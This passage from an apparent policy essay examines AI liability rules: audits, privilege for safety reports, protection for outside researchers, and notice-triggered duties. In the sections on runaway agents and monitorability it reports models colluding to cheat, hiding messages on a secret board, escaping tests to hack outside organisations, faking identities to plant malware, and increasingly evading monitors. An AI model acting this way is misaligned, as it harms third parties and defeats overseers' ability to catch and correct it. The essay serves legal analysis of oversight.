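Auditors who are both expert and independent are hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the leading testing organisations, and that some probably still hold shares in the companies they test. These organisations also rely on developers to grant access to the models voluntarily, so they have a strong reason not to offend them. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. To address auditors' ties to the companies, legislators could require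 auditors to sell their shares and could let a regulator, not the developer, choose the auditor.

An audit's usefulness also depends on which tests it includes. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own plan would miss a danger that the plan ignores. If the auditor could choose new tests, the audit would catch more, and the regulator would not have to predict every danger in advance, which avoids the mistake in the bicycle and mattress rules.

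### Keeping safety reports out of court

A legal privilege would let a developer write an honest safety report without worrying that claimants will use it as evidence. American law has precedents for this. A 2005 law protects certain reports on medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, though not the patients' medical records. In aviation, parties to a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident report, but they can use the factual reports of its investigators.

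In the strict-liability example with triple damages, a privilege that kept the test results out of court would reduce the cost of testing from $25 million to $15 million, and the developer would test again. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the same privilege would let a developer that had tested leave the flaw in place and owe nothing, because victims could no longer prove that it knew about the flaw. A privilege therefore makes sense only where the developer is liable regardless of what it knew, or where a regulator sees the results and can order a fix.

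Meta's case shows why the limits of a privilege matter. In October 2025 a trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect messages in which Meta's lawyers advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers, because the advice was meant to reduce the company's liability. A broad privilege for safety work would encourage companies to shield all their unwelcome research behind it. A narrower one could protect the analysis that a developer shares with a regulator and still leave claimants access to the raw test results and the records of the decision to release the model.

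US courts already exclude some evidence for a similar reason. Under the federal rules, a claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, so companies need not hesitate to make one. Courts have mostly not extended this protection to a company's own investigation of the accident, which a developer worried about liability would be tempted to skip.

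### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers are particularly valuable under an actual-knowledge rule because they can find flaws that the developer has no reason to look for. If a researcher reports the flaw in the example, the developer knows about it and will pay $50 million for the fix to avoid owing $200 million. The harm would then fall by three quarters, even though the developer wouldn't have run the test itself.

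A notice-triggered duty also gives developers a reason to keep researchers out, since each valid report creates an obligation. A company can ban the account of someone who tries to make its model misbehave, or threaten to sue for breach of its terms of use. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, wasn't written for people who study whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and could be withdrawn by a future administration. A statute could protect researchers who follow reasonable rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it.

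Researchers can test only the models they can access, so this protection doesn't help find risks in models that a developer uses only internally. It also works better for some risks than others. A student can safely check whether a chatbot invents criminal records, but testing whether a model helps people make a nerve agent may itself produce dangerous instructions, so a government laboratory or a vetted auditor is better placed to do it.

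## Whether a notice rule fits frontier models

A developer that is liable only after a notice has little reason to test its models. But duties to look for risks also have drawbacks, and there is a serious case for waiting until somebody complains.

### The case for waiting

Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot and one in a million is dangerous. A filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in a thousand. It stops 990 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations, but it also blocks about a million harmless ones, or roughly a thousand for each dangerous one it stops. The people it turns away will include nurses asking about overdoses and engineers checking their own networks for weaknesses. Under a notice rule, the developer instead responds to complaints about conversations that somebody already thinks went wrong.

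The person harmed also often knows things the developer can't easily find out. A man knows whether a court ever convicted him, and a photographer knows which licences she has sold. A notice rule leaves the checking to whoever can do it most easily. It also protects users' privacy, since a developer with a duty to watch for harm would have to search their conversations about illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

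Developers also cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A ladder maker can list most of the ways to fall off a ladder, but a developer has no such list of the ways a model's use can go wrong. Complaints are one way to build that list.

Duties to look for risks also burden some developers far more than others. A $5 million test costs 0.05% of annual sales for a developer that sells $10 billion, but 50% for a start-up that sells $10 million. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor the model's users, so a duty to do so would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Researchers who need to study a model's internals would lose access to such models, as would small firms that can't afford the leading companies' prices.

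Most of this is an argument against monitoring users, and much less of it applies to testing models. A developer can measure whether its model helps people make a virus without reading any user's conversations or blocking anyone. Lawmakers can exempt small developers with a threshold, as the EU and California do. The argument about unforeseeable uses is harder to answer, because a test finds only what somebody thought to test for. But it supports a notice rule only if a notice would come in time to help.

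### When a notice works

A notice rule needs four conditions to work well.

- The harm is a specific item, such as one picture or one sentence, that the developer can find or reproduce from the notice.
- Someone outside the company can see the harm and knows which company to write to.
- The notice arrives while there is still harm to prevent.
- The developer can remove the cause.

A pothole meets all four conditions. It stays in one place where anyone can see it, most of the people who might fall into it haven't yet, and the city can fill it. The four test harms fit these conditions less well.

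| Harm | Specific item? | Visible from outside? | Still time? | Can the developer remove the cause? | Does a notice rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of a photograph | Yes | Yes, if the photographer finds a copy or tries the model | Yes, for later copies | Usually, on its own servers | Yes |
| False accusation of a crime | Yes, but the model may invent others | Yes, once a reader tells the man | Only for later readers | Partly, by blocking the claim | Partly |
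| Agent breaks into a company | Yes, but only afterwards | Often not | Rarely for the first victim | Partly, by restricting the agent | Poorly |
| Help with a weapon | Rarely | Almost never | Probably not | Not once the attacker has the help | No |

The photographer's case is closest to the pothole case. She can type the title of her picture into the model and send the developer the prompt and the result, and money can compensate her for copies people made before her letter arrived. A letter from the falsely accused man also helps, but only against the accusations he has heard of, and Starbuck's case against Google shows how a model can go on to produce false accusations of different crimes.

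### Who noticed the runaway agents

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a group of its models could hack. The models began colluding to cheat and set up a secret message board, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up* says the messages went undetected for months. The two articles may be counting from different dates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes to May and the first break-ins at other companies to July.

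One of those companies was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the second half of July. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, then investigated with a contractor for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on their message board. Yudkowsky and his co-authors, who believe superhuman AI would kill everyone, say the public learned only then that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

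OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and hacked another organisation. None of the three organisations had noticed. An outside company, Irregular, had run the tests. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, little more than a week after OpenAI's announcement.

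In early August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its evaluations (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and OpenAI revealed on the same day that two more of its models had escaped from tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

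All of these disclosures came from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests. To notify Anthropic, a victim would have had to spot a break-in that it had missed, then trace it to a model in a private test. Hugging Face did publish its own account of the July break-in, so victims can sometimes see this kind of harm, but their notices come after the damage. Reporting duties that begin with awareness also do not help while staff are unaware. For example, the five-day deadline in the EU's code would not have started during the weeks when nobody at OpenAI had noticed the message board.

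Even after the discovery, the developer gives the first explanation of what happened. According to a critic's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The explanation determines the remedy, because a misconfigured test needs a better setup, while a model that knowingly attacks strangers needs different training. Anthropic's findings pointed to both problems, since its older models kept hacking after they had gathered evidence that they were on the open internet, although the newest model involved stopped.

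### Dangers that only insiders can see

For some risks, no one has been harmed yet and the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is very unlikely in its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

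It is hard to see who could have turned this into a notice. A member of the public couldn't have, because the reviewers based some of their doubts on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could have written one, but Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Although Anthropic did neither, a legal duty shouldn't depend on a notice that its recipient is allowed to suppress. The content would not have worked as a notice either. A warning like "your methods might miss this" identifies no item to remove, so under the rules for hosts it would count as general awareness and trigger no duty.

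The same report disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens conversations, had an eleven-month gap in its protection against chemical and biological weapons, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The outsiders most likely to discover such a gap are people who ask for dangerous help and get it, and they have no reason to report it. METR also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), but ordinary users never see that internal system.

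Insiders may also find models harder to monitor in future. Developers typically have one model read another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. On 2 December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

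This weakens negligence law as well as notice rules. If a model misbehaves without leaving a trace that a careful monitor could read, a court may find that the developer had no reason to know. A proactive duty could protect the evidence. For example, it could require a developer to test before release how often monitors catch the model in staged misbehaviour, and to restrict what the model may do if they catch it less often than they caught its predecessor.

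### Models that nobody can recall

Published weights fail the last of the four conditions because the developer can correct only its next version. Copies people have already downloaded will keep producing the photographer's picture.

AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, a hacking ability that appears in a closed model in January will reach a downloadable model between May and August, and a notice sent after that could not withdraw it. AISI measured hacking, and the gap may be different for biological weapons, but a notice could not withdraw a downloaded model with those abilities either.

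So a notice rule offers the least protection against harm from open-weight models, whose developers find proactive duties hardest to bear. Most of these models are far less capable than frontier models, so the burden on small developers is a good reason to exempt them from proactive duties. That burden doesn't justify exempting the few that come close, because once the weights are published, no duty on the developer can prevent the harm.

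### Notices from experts

Defenders of notice can answer that reports of danger should come from government testers, vetted researchers and rival developers rather than victims, and that one valid report could bind every developer. Feng's "trusted flaggers" are a limited version of this, since their reports would concern unlawful output from a particular service. In a broader scheme, AISI might find that one company's model escapes from a common kind of test environment. A public authority would check the finding and send every frontier developer a description of the danger and a way to test for it. Each developer would have perhaps 30 days to run the test, fix any problems and report back. Aviation regulators do something similar when they find a dangerous fault in one aircraft and order checks on others of the same type.

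The events of July suggest that this could work. OpenAI's announcement did not concern Anthropic's models, but it led Anthropic to search its records and find three break-ins that no victim had reported. Under an expert-notice law, every other frontier developer would have had to make the same search. Small developers would also benefit from a test that somebody else had paid to design. Makers of open-weight models might have several months' warning before their models reached the dangerous level.

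But such a notice identifies only a kind of danger, and it triggers a duty to investigate. That duty is therefore proactive, with a starting date that depends on an expert. It also works only if experts have already investigated, and at present they do so on terms that developers set.

Those terms have improved. According to Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six Staff of the Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. In November, however, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on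 redacted evidence. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but it is a serious obstacle to expert notices, because other developers would receive them. An authority that received the notices first could withhold the details and pass on only the test, although for biological weapons even the test may be too dangerous to circulate widely.

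Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more bluntly that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A legal right of access would address the last point, which is the strongest, but evaluators would still have social ties, which are harder to give up than shares.

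Government testers are more independent, but their testing can be interrupted. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident and resumed most of its testing only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A scheme that relied on one institute would have lost its best source of warnings about hacking for those weeks, just after the agents' actions had shown why they were needed.

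Rival developers are the best-informed senders of notices. Under an ordinary knowledge rule, a company that reports a danger creates obligations mainly for itself. If the report binds every developer, its competitors have to do the same work, so reporting puts it at less of a disadvantage. A large company could also abuse such a rule by reporting trivial dangers to burden smaller rivals, which is another reason for an authority to check reports before they bind anyone.

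### Duties without a reliable test

Expert notices depend on somebody knowing how to find the danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic says in its report that its models may also recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing and verifying companies' safety claims is premature. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring what models can do is also becoming more difficult.

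A law cannot sensibly require a company to pass a test that doesn't exist, but some precautions don't depend on such a test. Checking whether Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet required no theory of misalignment, and would probably have prevented all three break-ins. The changes AISI made after its own incident were mostly of this kind. It tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. Monitoring is the least dependable of these because, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A duty to contain experimental models should therefore cover the network connections as well as the software that monitors the agents.

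The law can also require developers to show their evidence, which is Cotra's main demand. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the public must rely on opaque judgement. If a company publishes its reasoning, others can find mistakes in it, and the debate may lead to a better test. But companies want to protect their secrets, and the redactions in METR's November assessment show how much they may hold back. An authority with full access could at least decide which redactions are justified, a decision Anthropic now makes itself.

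Standards can also change as the science does. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in how developers train and test frontier models. A statute could require developers to follow the current guidance or explain publicly why they don't. Legislators would then not have to write the tests themselves or amend the law whenever a better test appeared.

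The hardest decision is what to do when a test gives no answer. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that the models score so high that the results no longer show how capable they are. A lenient rule would let the developer carry on until someone proved a danger, which would again give it a reason not to find out. A stricter rule would treat an uninformative test like a bad result, requiring the developer to assume that the model has the ability in question and apply the safeguards for it. The stricter rule fits the reasoning in METR's October review, because a developer whose best assurance is that its models aren't yet very capable loses that assurance once it can't measure what they can do.

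The objection is that nobody can prove a frontier model safe, so a rule that treats doubt as danger could stop development. It would do so if developers had to abandon any model in doubt. If they could respond with tighter containment, slower release and more monitoring, a developer that runs its model on its own servers could comply and still sell access. These measures would not be enough for a developer that wants to publish the weights, which would have to wait for better tests. For the most capable models, that would be a loss to researchers and small firms, and whether it is justified depends on how bad the worst misuse could be.
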